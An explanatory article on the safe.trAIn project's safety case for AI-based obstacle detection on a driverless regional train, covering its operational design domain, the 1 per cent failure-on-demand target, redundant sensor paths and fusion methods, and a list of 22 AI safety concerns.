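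Weiß, Drabek and colleagues at Fraunhofer distinguish an ODD taxonomy from an ODD description. The taxonomy is a tree of conditions that could matter to any driverless train, with a way of measuring each one. For example, it might have a weather branch that includes rain, measured in millimetres per hour. The description applies the taxonomy to a particular service by setting limits, such as no more than 10 millimetres of rain per hour and a speed of up to 115 km/h. A manufacturer can reuse the taxonomy for another line and write a new description.

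No special tool for writing an ODD existed when the project began, so Fraunhofer built one, the ODD Workbench. Engineers use it to write the taxonomy and the description as structured text that a computer can read. This lets people with different tasks work from the same definitions:

- **Training.** Developers compare the labels on their images with the ODD and look for conditions that the images don't cover.
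- **Testing.** Testers derive scenarios from the ODD and report how much of it they have covered.
- **Operation.** A monitor on the train checks whether conditions are moving outside the ODD.

Terms in the ODD must be matched to the labels on the training images before the two can be compared, because data sets use different names for the same thing. For example, a data set may use "pedestrian" where the ODD uses "person". In the Workbench, engineers specify which terms correspond, and the tool generates scripts that convert the labels. It then shows the overlaps and gaps in a diagram.

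Single conditions are much easier to cover than combinations. An ODD with ten attributes and four possible values for each has 40 values to cover but more than a million combinations. A data set can include images of rain, dusk, curves and crouching people but none of a person crouching on a curve in the rain at dusk.

The project also wanted to use the ODD as a basis for the safety argument. Zeller cites a 2024 conference paper on this approach, *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, by Weiss, Zeller and colleagues. Such an argument holds only if the ODD is complete enough. If the ODD omits a condition that affects the detector, developers may collect no images of that condition, testers may not test for it, and the monitor on the train may not check for it.

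The evidence that the ODD is complete comes mostly from how Weiß and colleagues drew it up. They started from ODDs for cars and existing formal descriptions of the railway, wrote a first version, discussed it in workshops with different groups of experts and revised it repeatedly. They cite as a sign of quality that their taxonomy became the starting point for a published specification. This makes it unlikely that the ODD lacks anything obvious, but it is weaker evidence that the ODD covers rare conditions, which experts are also likely to forget.

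The Workbench can't fully close this gap, because it compares the ODD with labels written by people who may have overlooked the same conditions. If neither the ODD nor the labels mention low sun glaring off wet rails, the tool won't flag the omission. Testers also need a source of conditions that nobody thought to list, such as accident records or long recordings from ordinary journeys.

The published specification is DIN DKE SPEC 99004, "Specification of ODD in Rail". Fraunhofer initiated and led the work, and railway experts from outside the project helped develop the taxonomy further. The document also describes how to use an ODD when developing a railway application. VDE presents it as a reliable basis for companies and test centres to define the limits of AI applications. It gives them a common structure, but they still have to choose the limits for their own train and show that the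 detector works within them.

Deriving tests from an ODD remains difficult. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) project page *ATO application scenarios* describes research on test scenarios for automatic train operation (ATO) that runs from May 2024 to April 2027. The researchers aim for a method that is usable in practice, but they will not deliver final, executable test cases for an ODD because the project's scope is too limited.

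### Why the target counts failures on demand

According to Meller and colleagues, a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. The partners therefore chose the probability of failure on demand (PFD) over an hourly failure rate, which would be misleading here. A detector that never detects anything would fail only once in 10,000 hours on a train that runs 5,000 hours a year and meets an obstacle every two years.

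Recall is the share of dangerous obstacles that the system detects, and the partners set the PFD equal to 1 minus recall:

*PFD = 1 − recall = FN / (TP + FN)*

TP (true positives) is the number of dangerous obstacles the system detects, and FN (false negatives) is the number it misses. If the system detects 990 out of 1,000, its recall is 99 per cent and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 per cent. The project adopted a PFD of 1 per cent as the basic safety requirement for the whole function.

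The formula doesn't include false alarms. A system that reported an obstacle everywhere would have a PFD of zero, but the train couldn't run. The project therefore needs a separate limit on unnecessary braking, and the detector has to meet both limits with the same settings.

The result also depends on what counts as a demand. A camera may take several hundred images of a person while the train approaches. If testers count each image as a demand, a detector that finds the person in only 60 per cent of them has poor recall, even if it first found the person early enough for the train to stop. A detector can also score well on a test set of mostly close-up images and still detect people too late for the train to stop. Zeller proposes to measure recall on a set of scenarios and to judge each hit or miss against the definition of the safety function. A scenario is a better unit than an image,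 provided the definition includes a deadline for detection.

Obstacles missed because of equipment failures count towards the same 1 per cent. If a camera or computer has failed unnoticed in 0.2 per cent of the encounters, only 0.8 per cent remains for obstacles that the working system overlooks. Recall measured on recorded images doesn't include such failures, so the developer has to add them separately.

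### Where the 1 per cent comes from

Under the EU's Common Safety Method, Regulation 402/2013, a company can show in three ways that the risk from a change to the railway is acceptable. It can follow recognised codes of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in accepted use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Safety-critical machine learning has no recognised code, and Thomas and Conrad consider driverless metros, with their protected tracks, too different for a full comparison. This leaves an explicit estimate or a comparison with the human driver, and safe.trAIn used elements of both.

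For the explicit estimate, safety experts drew event trees. An event tree starts from an event, here a dangerous obstacle on the track, and branches wherever things can go well or badly. Each branch has a probability, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to find how often the obstacle leads to an accident that way.

As an invented example, suppose that a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in two years, that the detector misses 1 per cent of them, and that one collision in ten injures passengers. The detector's misses then lead to injuries 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years for a single train. In a fleet of 500 trains, this would happen about once in four years. To set a target, analysts decide how many accidents are acceptable and work backwards to the miss rate that would lead to that number.

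Meller and colleagues report that the event trees gave a PFD of 1 per cent, but they do not give the frequencies behind it. Those frequencies matter because multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If three estimates could each be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27, which is more than the factor of ten between neighbouring safety integrity levels (SILs).

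The project had planned to identify hazards and risks through an explicit risk analysis in a technical safety plan, but decided to use the driver as the reference system instead. Zeller summarises the target as "overall as good as driver".

This comparison makes most of the event tree unnecessary. If the driverless train runs on the same line at the same speed, it meets the same obstacles and its collisions do the same harm, so these terms cancel out. The machine's maximum allowed miss rate is then the driver's miss rate, and this target is only as accurate as the estimate of that rate.

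The sources differ on how the project reached its figure. Zeller presents it as a comparison with the driver, based on a study called ATO-Risk "and further analysis". Thomas and Conrad discuss it under explicit risk estimation, as an extension of work by Braband and colleagues. Röhrig explains that an event tree seemed more suitable than ATO-Risk's own method. These accounts can all be true, because a project may try several methods and find that they agree. An assessor would still need one complete derivation. If the methods all rely on the same estimate of driver performance, their agreement adds little support for the figure.

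The word "overall" in Zeller's summary allows a machine to miss people whom any driver would notice, as long as it makes up for this elsewhere, for example because a laser scanner works in the dark and doesn't get tired. The number of accidents could then stay the same while their causes changed. Passengers and the public may find it hard to accept that a train hit somebody in plain view, even if the system has saved others at night.

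### How often a driver misses an obstacle

Meller and colleagues take the driver's error probability of 1 per cent from Hinzen's *Der Einfluss des menschlichen Fehlers auf die Sicherheit der Eisenbahn*, a 1993 work from RWTH Aachen University on how human error in general affects railway safety. The figure is a round number and more than 30 years old.

A general error rate is a reasonable starting point for tasks such as reading signals, which drivers do many times a day at places they know, but less so for detecting obstacles, which are rare and can appear anywhere. People tend to overlook rare events during long, monotonous tasks. A single percentage also can't represent the chance of missing both a lorry on a straight track by day and a person lying between the rails at night. The 1 per cent figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, but it is weak evidence for a limit that decides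 whether a train may carry passengers.

ATO-Sense, a study commissioned by the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research and the Federal Railway Authority, examined how well train drivers see. The Technical University of Berlin coordinated it, with DLR, DB Systemtechnik and Siemens Mobility as partners. The researchers used simulators to measure how reliably and quickly people detect obstacles, how their errors are distributed, and how attention and fatigue affect their performance. They used the results to build a model of human perception that can serve as a benchmark for sensors.

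Simulator studies may overstate how well drivers detect obstacles. Participants have to meet many obstacles in a short time, or the study would take years, so they probably expect them more than a driver on an ordinary shift does. Even so, data on detecting obstacles are better evidence than a general error rate. Meller and colleagues write that safe.trAIn took up the results of ATO-Sense, but they cite Hinzen for the driver's error probability in their requirements.

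Other estimates of driver performance are far from 1 per cent. Thomas and Conrad call an assumption of one human error in 1,000 hours simplistic and note that it would lead to comparatively strict targets. This is probably because, if an obstacle is in view for 20 seconds, a driver with that error rate would make an error in only about one encounter in 180,000.

They contrast this with findings by Lahneche and colleagues (2024) that only 30 per cent of collisions can be avoided even in good visibility, because drivers have little chance of detecting obstacles and reacting in time. If a detector only had to match this 70 per cent failure rate, even a poor one could be judged as good as a driver.

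Hinzen's 1 per cent and the 70 per cent can both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose just over 30 per cent of obstacles come into view early enough for the train to stop, and the driver notices 99 per cent of these. The driver then prevents 30 per cent of collisions and misses only 1 per cent of the obstacles for which the train could have stopped. Most of the remaining collisions happen because the obstacle appears too late or the braking distance is too long.

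This is a coherent way to justify the target. A detector that sees as far as a driver and misses 1 per cent of avoidable obstacles would prevent about as many collisions as the driver does. The argument requires the project to define a demand as an obstacle for which the train can still stop, or at least brake usefully. The project would also have to show that the detector's range equals the driver's, which can't be inferred from the recall figure alone.

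Thomas and Conrad conclude that the industry needs to rethink how it uses the driver as a reference. They say better figures could come from a German working group on DIN SPEC 91516, which deals with human performance in driving as a basis for specifying AI.

### Whether 1 per cent means SIL 2

The partners equate a PFD of 1 per cent with SIL 2. The full IEC 61508 scale for rarely needed functions has four bands:

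| Level | PFD | Upper limit as a miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to below 10% | 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to below 1% | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to below 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to below 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

A miss rate of exactly 1 per cent strictly belongs to SIL 1, so the project's target counts as SIL 2 only if it means "less than 1 per cent". Zeller's summary gives the target as approximately 1 per cent, which doesn't settle whether it is SIL 1 or SIL 2. A detector with a true miss rate of 1.2 per cent would fit that wording but fall in SIL 1. A developer could aim for 0.5 per cent to leave a margin, but would need about twice as many test encounters to demonstrate it.

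A deeper difficulty with using the table at all is that IEC 61508 calculates PFD for hardware that breaks at random and stays broken until a test reveals it. An emergency valve might fail dangerously twice in a million hours. If technicians test it once a year, it is out of order about 0.9 per cent of the time on average, which is its PFD. The standard doesn't assign such a figure to mistakes in software.

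A network that overlooks crouching people may do so every time, rather than being out of order for 1 per cent of the time. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) then depends on what share of the people on the track are crouching, and so partly on the line. If the train moves to a line with more maintenance work, the PFD can rise even if the hardware and network stay the same. Safe.trAIn's formula is still a sensible way to count misses, but it extends the standard. A low miss rate would also not replace the development work that SIL 2 requires.

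Siemens Mobility cites ATO-Risk in support of SIL 2. ATO-Risk is a study of acceptable risk in driverless operation, done for the same two authorities that commissioned ATO-Sense. Meller and colleagues write that ATO-Risk's results confirmed the project's safety target, but Röhrig concludes that its analysis of obstacle detection does not fully apply to safe.trAIn.

ATO-Risk's method relied heavily on the Risk Score Matrix from DIN VDE V 0831-103, a German pre-standard. Analysts using the matrix assess how severe an accident could be, then consider "barriers" that make it rarer or less harmful. With enough barriers, they can lower the safety requirement. Röhrig notes that the matrix has gained little importance in European standardisation, whereas the Common Safety Method applies throughout the EU.

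He also finds the barriers very hard to transfer to machine learning, especially where they depend on periodic tests. An annual test can reveal that a sensor has broken since the last one, but a network with unchanged weights will overlook the same person at every test. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to treating 1 minus recall as a PFD in the usual IEC 61508 sense.

ATO-Risk is also not a fully independent confirmation, because Siemens Mobility both led that study and developed safe.trAIn's architecture and requirements. TÜV Rheinland was a partner in both projects, which gives its doubts about the transfer some weight. The two companies don't directly contradict each other, because SIL 2 may be the right result even if one of the analyses behind it doesn't apply. But agreement between the projects can't replace a derivation for this detector.

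Thomas and Conrad report that Braband and colleagues (2023) derived safety requirements for selected functions of automated driving, ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. Braband, who works for Siemens Mobility, had earlier set out the approach for ATO-Risk, so the results probably belong to the same line of research. The requirement therefore depends heavily on the function being analysed. Safe.trAIn applies a single figure to all track monitoring, although a fallen tree mainly endangers the passengers and a trespasser is mainly in danger from the train.

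Thomas and Conrad find that published analyses of the safety target partly differ. They call for further work because the entire safety argument depends on that target. A detector could miss almost one dangerous obstacle in ten under a SIL 1 target, but fewer than one in a thousand under SIL 3.

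## The detection system and its redundant paths

The safe.trAIn partners relied on more than one detector to keep the miss rate down to 1 per cent. According to Zeller, the system contains redundancies to cope with faults and with the imperfections of its perception components. Railways have long used redundancy against hardware failures, for example by running two identical computers and comparing their results. Running two copies of the same neural network doesn't catch its mistakes, because both copies overlook the same person. The partners therefore planned dissimilar paths, detection channels with different sensors or algorithms, which are less likely to fail together.

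### From the sensors to the brakes

Siemens Mobility divided the obstacle detector into five functions: Detect, Build Scene, Analyze Scene, Assess Situation and Monitoring. The division follows an established pattern for combining sensor data, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US military research group. Meller and colleagues report that R2DATO, a European research project on automated trains, accepted it as a reference architecture.

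In one example, a train travelling at 100 km/h approaches a worker standing between the rails. Cameras and laser scanners record the worker, and detectors mark where in the data a person seems to be (Detect). Fusion software merges these detections into one model of the surroundings, which also contains the train's position and speed and the course of the track (Build Scene). The system then compares the worker's position with the zones along the track and finds that the worker is in the danger zone (Analyze Scene). Given the train's speed, it triggers the brakes (Assess Situation). Monitors check the components and their results throughout.

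The train needs about 460 m to stop from this speed. If a detector first marks the worker at 550 m, the system has about three seconds to confirm the detection before it is too late to stop. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues say that methods from road vehicles don't transfer easily to rail, partly because trains need a longer sensor range.

Zeller's diagram of the system shows these inputs and components:

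| Input | Component | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Object detector without machine learning | Objects ahead |
| Laser scanner | Object detector with machine learning | Objects ahead |
| Camera | Detector for people and large objects, with machine learning | People and large objects ahead |
| Camera | Track detector | Course of the track |
| Satellite positioning and digital map | Localisation | Position of the train on the line |

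The detailed design includes alternative detectors and fusion methods, and no single train would use them all. Siemens Mobility calls it a "150% model" because a given configuration activates only some of them. This let the partners compare their algorithms within one system. For a safety case, however, the developer has to choose and test one configuration, because the obstacles that both detectors miss may differ from one pair to another.

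Siemens Mobility dropped a planned analysis of reliability, availability and maintenance because the number and type of sensors depend so much on the operator's rules and the surroundings. Undetected equipment failures count towards the 1 per cent, so a manufacturer would have to carry out this analysis for an actual train.

### Finding the track

The track detector uses a neural network to assign each pixel of a camera image to a class, such as track or background. Software then converts the result into a three-dimensional course of the line, using the camera's calibration (its position, angle and lens properties) and constraints specific to railways, such as the fixed 1.435 m distance between standard-gauge rails. In a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 30-degree view, the rails are only about 18 pixels apart at 600 m.

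If vibration turns the camera by a tenth of a degree, everything at 600 m appears about 1 m to one side. In *safe.trAIn – sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of Hochschule Düsseldorf, Geerkens and Sieberichs (2025) describe a method for correcting the camera's orientation from its known position and the largely known position of the rails in the image. They did not fully implement it during the project. A possible weakness is that the track detector relies on the calibration to locate the rails. If the software picks out the wrong rails, it may adjust the calibration to fit them.

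All paths that detect objects depend on the position of the track. If the system assigns obstacles to the wrong track in 1 per cent of encounters, it uses up its whole allowance for errors, even if the object detectors miss nothing. The digital map and satellite positioning can be used to check the camera. Siemens Mobility made such a map for the project's test site, which belongs to the railway company Havelländische Eisenbahn in Berlin, and had particular difficulty joining the track centre lines at switches and crossings. The system most needs the map there, because a train can take more than one route.

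### Finding people and large obstacles

One of Siemens Mobility's person detectors uses PanopticFCN, a deep neural network for panoptic segmentation. The network assigns every pixel to a class and separates individual objects of the same class, so two workers standing side by side count as two people, and the system can follow one if the other steps off the track. Siemens Mobility adapted the network to railways with active learning, in which developers select the most useful new images for each round of training, often those for which the network's predictions are least certain. The project trained its detectors on public data such as OSDaR23, a collection of railway sensor recordings, and on Siemens Mobility's recordings from earlier research.

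A deep network of this kind is hard to explain. Siemens Mobility therefore also developed a person detector from a radial basis function (RBF) network, which has only three layers: an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer. Each unit in the hidden layer has a centre, which works like a stored example, and responds more strongly the closer the input is to it. A common form of the response is

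*φ(x) = exp(−‖x − c‖² / 2σ²)*

where *x* is the input, *c* the centre and *σ* the width of the unit. The response is 1 if the input matches the centre exactly, about 0.61 at a distance of *σ* and about 0.01 at a distance of 3*σ*. The output layer adds up the responses, each multiplied by a weight.

If the network classifies a shape as a person, an engineer can see which units responded most strongly and look at the training images closest to their centres. If hardly any unit responds, the input is unlike the stored examples, and the system can treat this as a warning. Meller and colleagues attribute the network's good explainability to its small number of layers, but it also depends on the input. If the input contains the height and distance of each shape, an engineer can understand why two shapes are similar. If another deep network calculates the input values, the engineer can trace the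 classification back only to numbers that nobody can interpret.

Hochschule Düsseldorf worked with the engineering company ITQ on an RBF classifier and looked for a way to give it the distances to objects. An external contractor helped the university study disparity maps, which record how far each point shifts between the images of two cameras mounted side by side. Near objects shift more than distant ones. With two cameras like those described above, mounted 1 m apart, a one-pixel error in the shift changes the calculated distance by about 1.3 m at 100 m, but by almost 50 m at 600 m. Stereo vision can therefore help separate a nearby person from the background, but it measures distance poorly at the range the project needed. The university also used the maps to identify unreliable parts of an image.

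Siemens Mobility built a detector for large obstacles on foundation models, which are networks that their developers have pretrained on very large, general datasets. This pretraining suits large obstacles because they vary widely and rarely appear in railway recordings. However, a train manufacturer usually has no control over the pretraining data. It can test how well the finished detector works on the railway, but it can hardly show an assessor which scenes the network was trained on.

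Even a broadly trained detector may encounter an object that fits none of its classes. In its final report, *safe.trAIn*, Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg describes examining ways to connect the detectors with software that recognises out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. The system could then react to a large unknown object without identifying it.

### Three levels of sensor fusion

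The project combined the sensor data in three stages. Low-level fusion merges measurements of the same type, such as points from two laser scanners. Mid-level fusion combines two-dimensional and three-dimensional data, such as the box a camera detector draws around a person and the laser points in the same direction. High-level fusion merges the detections from all sources and follows each object over time. Siemens AG developed the mid level and Siemens Mobility the high level.

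Mid-level fusion is a learned component, and Meller and colleagues count it among the AI detectors for which the project generated validation reports. Geerkens and Sieberichs list "CLOCS fusion" as a topic of the safety argument, which probably refers to the same component. CLOCs is a published method in which a small neural network compares possible objects from a camera detector and a laser detector and gives them new scores. The camera and laser paths merge at this stage, so having two sensors does not help if the network wrongly gives a low score to an object that both detectors found.

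High-level fusion uses a Kalman filter to estimate measurable properties such as an object's position. The filter predicts the new position from the last estimate and corrects it with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain:

*new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)*

*K = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₘ)*

Here *σₚ* is the uncertainty of the prediction and *σₘ* that of the measurement. If the filter predicts that the worker is 397 m away, with an uncertainty of 10 m, and a sensor measures 391 m, with an uncertainty of 5 m, *K* is 100 / 125 = 0.8. The new estimate is 392.2 m, and its uncertainty falls to about 4.5 m. Further measurements make the estimate more precise.

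The filter reduces random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not constant ones. If a misaligned camera places a worker 1 m too far to the left in every image, the filter keeps that error. After 100 measurements with random errors of 3 m each, the calculated uncertainty can fall to about 0.3 m, even though the position is still wrong by 1 m. The system may then place the worker outside the danger zone with high confidence.

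The high-level fusion uses Dempster-Shafer combination to determine whether an object exists and what class it belongs to. Each path divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers and can assign part of it to "unknown". This lets the software distinguish a camera that shows an empty track from one that shows nothing because it is dark.

The following invented figures show how it works for the existence of an object:

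| Source | Object exists | No object | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera path | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Laser path | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Combined | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

To combine the paths, the software multiplies each weight in one row by each weight in the other. Pairing "exists" with "exists" or "unknown" supports existence, and these products add up to 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.75. Pairing "exists" with "no object" is a contradiction, with a total weight of 0.05. The software discards the contradictory weight and divides the remaining weights by 0.95, so 0.75 becomes 0.79. If the camera were completely blinded, its whole weight would be "unknown" and the combined result would equal the laser path's.

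The method can produce badly wrong results when the paths contradict each other. If the camera path gives 0.99 to "person" and 0.01 to "animal", and the laser path gives 0.99 to "bush" and 0.01 to "animal", the rule gives "animal" a weight of 1 because it is the only answer both paths support, even though each gave it only 0.01. A safe system therefore has to monitor how much weight it discards and react if the amount is large. The rule also assumes that the sources are independent, so if both paths make the same mistake, the software counts it as two pieces of evidence.

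### The monitors of the fusion stage

Since all paths meet in the high-level fusion, Siemens Mobility designed two monitors for it. The Late Fusion Monitor works outside the data path and checks the fusion's postconditions, the conditions that must hold once the fusion has finished. For example, one might require that every object a detector reports with high confidence also appear in the fused result. The High Level Supervisor is part of the data path and checks the fusion's output list for implausible objects and breaks in continuity, such as a person six metres tall or a lorry that suddenly disappears.

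These monitors can catch errors that the fusion introduces, but they are little use if every detector misses the worker, because the list of objects is then wrong but still consistent. Other monitors have to check whether the detectors can handle the scene. Hochschule Düsseldorf considered one based on QI², its measure of data quality, but dropped the idea for lack of resources.

Magdeburg proposed alternative paths and checks that the system would activate automatically when a prediction is too uncertain. This requires the detectors to report their uncertainty correctly, because a network that misses a person but reports high confidence would not activate a fallback. The Kalman filter and the Dempster-Shafer combination also depend on these uncertainty values, which determine how much weight each path receives. According to Zeller's diagram, the project only partially implemented calculating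 uncertainty and passing it from one component to the next, for example in the high-level fusion.

### How much a second path reduces misses

If two paths each miss 10 per cent of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of encounters. Two fairly weak detectors would then meet the project's target of 1 per cent, provided the train brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle. But if the misses tend to occur together, the benefit shrinks quickly. For two paths with the same miss rate *p*, the joint miss rate is

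*P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)*

where *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, from 0 for independent paths to 1 for paths that always miss the same obstacles. With *p* = 10 per cent and *ρ* = 0.2, the result is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 2.8 per cent. This means that when one path misses an obstacle, the other misses it 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

| Correlation | Joint misses if each path misses 10% | Highest miss rate per path that keeps joint misses at 1% |
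|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even paths that use different sensors can easily have a correlation of 0.2 between their misses. Suppose one encounter in ten takes place in heavy rain, where each path misses half of the obstacles, and that each path misses 5.5 per cent in other weather. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both paths miss the same obstacle in about 2.8 per cent of all encounters, and nine-tenths of these joint misses happen in the rain. Using a camera and a laser scanner instead of two cameras removes some shared causes of failure, such as darkness, but fog, heavy rain and masts that hide obstacles still affect both sensors.

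Developers can introduce further shared causes of failure, for example by training both detectors on the same recordings. If these recordings contain no crouching people, both networks may miss crouching people. A detector without machine learning helps here because gaps in the training data don't affect it, although it can have its own weaknesses. PanopticFCN and the RBF network, which both detect people in camera images, use different algorithms but both need a usable image.

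The project used a "capability matrix" to compare the sensors and algorithms of each path on several criteria, including explainability. The matrix helps developers choose paths with different strengths. They still need to count how often the paths miss the same obstacle, because two paths with different strengths in the matrix may still fail in the same scenes.

### Braking on one report or on two

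The calculation so far assumes an OR rule, under which the system reports an obstacle if at least one path does. An AND rule requires both paths to report it. The comparison of the two rules assumes that each path also gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of the kilometres with a clear track, or two per 100 km, and, for simplicity, that the correlation between the paths is the same for false alarms as for misses.

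| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.2 | False alarms per 100 km, independent | False alarms per 100 km, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path alone | 10% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| OR | 1% | 2.8% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| AND | 19% | 17.2% | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The OR rule reduces misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. The train would brake without reason about four times per 100 km, which would make it unusable. The AND rule almost eliminates false alarms if the paths are independent, but it nearly doubles the misses, to almost a fifth of all obstacles, which would be unsafe.

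According to Meller and colleagues, the high-level fusion combines AND and OR logic to balance high detection rates against few false alarms. A simple way to do this is to use three paths and brake if any two detect an obstacle. With the error rates above, three independent paths would miss 2.8 per cent of obstacles and give about 0.12 false alarms per 100 km. This is a much better compromise, but the miss rate is still almost three times the target. To meet the target, each path would have to miss no more than about 6 per cent of obstacles, or fewer if the paths' errors were correlated.

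The threshold chosen for the Dempster-Shafer combination has a similar effect. In the example above, support for the object's existence is 0.60 from the camera path alone, 0.50 from the laser path alone and 0.79 from both together. A system with a braking threshold of 0.45 would react to either path alone, like an OR rule, whereas one with a threshold of 0.70 would need both. A developer can therefore shift the balance by changing the threshold, and the safety case has to justify the value chosen.

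Combining detections over time also helps filter out random false alarms, which rarely appear in the same place in several images. But if the network misses a worker because of their posture in the first of ten images taken in one second, it will probably miss them in the other nine, so the ten images are not independent chances to find the worker.

### What the failure mode analyses contributed

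The engineers used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for weaknesses in the design. For each component, they listed how it can fail, the possible causes, the consequences for the system and measures that could prevent or limit the harm. For example, a dirty camera lens may hide a person. Software could detect the loss of contrast, and a laser scanner could cover the same area.

Siemens Mobility and Siemens AG carried out four such analyses as examples, for the camera sensor, the track detector, the mid-level fusion and the high-level fusion. They also analysed the whole system and repeatedly added the resulting safety measures to the architecture. The high-level fusion provides several measures required of the system, including combining uncertainties with the Kalman filter and Dempster-Shafer method. To find the failure modes, Siemens Mobility gave each component's developers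 a questionnaire that covered the conditions the component's input and output must satisfy. The answers also revealed gaps in the implementation.

The four examples include neither a person detector nor the large-obstacle detector, which are central to the system. An FMEA would also be less informative for these detectors, because engineers can list "overlooks a person" as a failure mode and "too few similar training images" as a cause, but they can't list every scene in which the detector will overlook someone or derive how often it will. FMEA also usually considers one failure at a time, while the benefit of redundant paths depends on how often two fail together. The analyses could therefore show where the system needed a second path or a monitor, but not whether the chosen ones were good enough.

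### The planned paths and the prototype

Meller and colleagues write that the safety architecture integrates different sensors and both AI-based and conventional detection paths, and that this provides robustness and redundancy. Röhrig, who assessed safe.trAIn for TÜV Rheinland, says the project considered dissimilar paths but did not implement them. He agrees that they can be useful for safety, but only if a careful analysis shows that they work.

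The two accounts seem to refer to different things. Meller and colleagues describe the architecture, which contains a path without machine learning. For the prototype, they list an AI-based track detector, several AI-based person detectors, an AI-based detector for large obstacles and several fusion methods, but no conventional object detector. Judging by Siemens Mobility's own list, Röhrig is right about the most important difference between the paths. His wording is perhaps too sweeping for the rest, because the prototype had person detectors with different algorithms and a fusion stage for camera and laser data.

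Röhrig also finds it unclear whether combining the components improves overall performance. This is the more serious objection, because the project relied on redundancy to reach its 1 per cent target. A combination can perform worse than its best component, for instance if the fusion discards correct detections from a good path because a weaker one doesn't confirm them.

Developers could check whether the paths fail independently by running them all on the same test encounters and counting how often they miss the same obstacle. This would take many encounters. In 200 encounters, two paths that each miss 10 per cent of obstacles would both miss about 2 if their misses were independent and between 5 and 6 if the correlation were 0.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 encounters, the expected numbers would be 10 and 28, which are far enough apart to distinguish. The same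 question applies to other railway designs with redundant channels, such as that of Peleska and colleagues. Until someone makes this count for the safe.trAIn detectors, a safety case can't use the product of their individual miss rates as evidence that the system meets its target.

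## The argument built from a list of AI-specific concerns

The partners always intended the safety case to rest on more than redundancy, which is one of five pillars in the strategy Meller and colleagues describe. The most original part of the strategy is a list of 22 known weaknesses of machine learning. Developers work through the list and show that they have dealt with every weakness that applies to their detector.

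### The five pillars

| Pillar | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|
| Process | Their development process covered everything the final argument needs, including the ODD and the list of weaknesses |
| Unconventional redundancy | Different sensors, algorithms and processing paths make up for each other's faults |
| Causal understanding | The system gives the right results for the right reasons |
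| Testing | Tests with real and simulated data reach an acceptable coverage |
| Monitoring in service | The train notices when its detectors become unreliable |

Causal understanding is the least familiar of these concerns to a railway engineer. A track detector might learn to recognise the gravel around the rails instead of the rails themselves. It would do well in most tests but lose the track on a level crossing, where the rails run through asphalt. Zeller describes three steps for finding such errors. Developers first make each component's inputs and outputs observable, putting more effort into components that affect safety more. They then apply methods for explaining the component's results, where this is possible and useful. Finally, a railway expert reviews the component's behaviour in detail with help from a perception expert. Meller and colleagues, like Zeller, concede that nobody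 can explain the whole chain from pixels to braking, so the review covers one component at a time.

Zeller argues that the pillars can compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, a learned function behaves less predictably than a conventional one, so the train needs stricter monitoring in service. This is reasonable, since no single kind of evidence is strong enough. But he gives no rule for how much monitoring makes up for a given gap in the tests, so developers and assessors would have to negotiate this for each train.

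The pillars also share a weak point, the ODD. A condition missing from it weakens the process, testing and monitoring pillars at the same time, so the five pillars support the argument less than they would if they were independent.

### The 22 concerns

The list is part of a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, which Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues describe in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). They argue that established safety methods work less well where there is a gap between what developers want a system to do and what they can specify. They propose to close this gap by identifying the problems that machine learning adds and showing that each is absent or under control. They call these problems AI safety concerns, defined as underlying AI-specific issues that may make a system less safe.

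The project took its concerns from published lists and adapted them to the train. The examples in the table are invented.

| No. | Concern | Example in an obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate specification of the ODD | The stated conditions don't mention snow on the rails |
| 2 | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | Nobody sets a distance by which the system must detect a person |
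| 3 | Insufficient development documentation | Nobody can tell which images trained the released version |
| 4 | Inappropriate transparency to stakeholders | The operator doesn't know that detection gets worse at dusk |
| 5 | AI-related hardware issues | The computer on the train takes too long over each image |
| 6 | Untrustworthy data source | A supplier can't say where its images come from |
| 7 | Missing data understanding | Developers overlook that all night images show one station |
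| 8 | Discriminative data bias | The detector finds adults more reliably than children |
| 9 | Inaccurate data labels | Annotators overlook distant people |
| 10 | Insufficient data representation | Hardly any images show crouching people |
| 11 | Inappropriate data splitting | Almost identical images are in the training and test data |
| 12 | Problems with synthetic data | Simulated rain looks different from real rain |
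| 13 | Poor model design choices | The network shrinks images until distant people disappear |
| 14 | Over- and underfitting | The network memorises its training scenes |
| 15 | Lack of explainability | Nobody can find out why the network missed a person |
| 16 | Unreliability in corner cases | A worker carrying a large panel doesn't look like a person |
| 17 | Lack of robustness | Dust on the lens hides people from the network |
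| 18 | Uncertainty concerns | The network reports high confidence in wrong answers |
| 19 | Integration issues | Two components use different coordinates |
| 20 | Operational data issues | The train's camera produces darker images than the test camera |
| 21 | Data drift | New kinds of vehicle appear at level crossings |
| 22 | Concept drift | The correct answer for the same scene changes |

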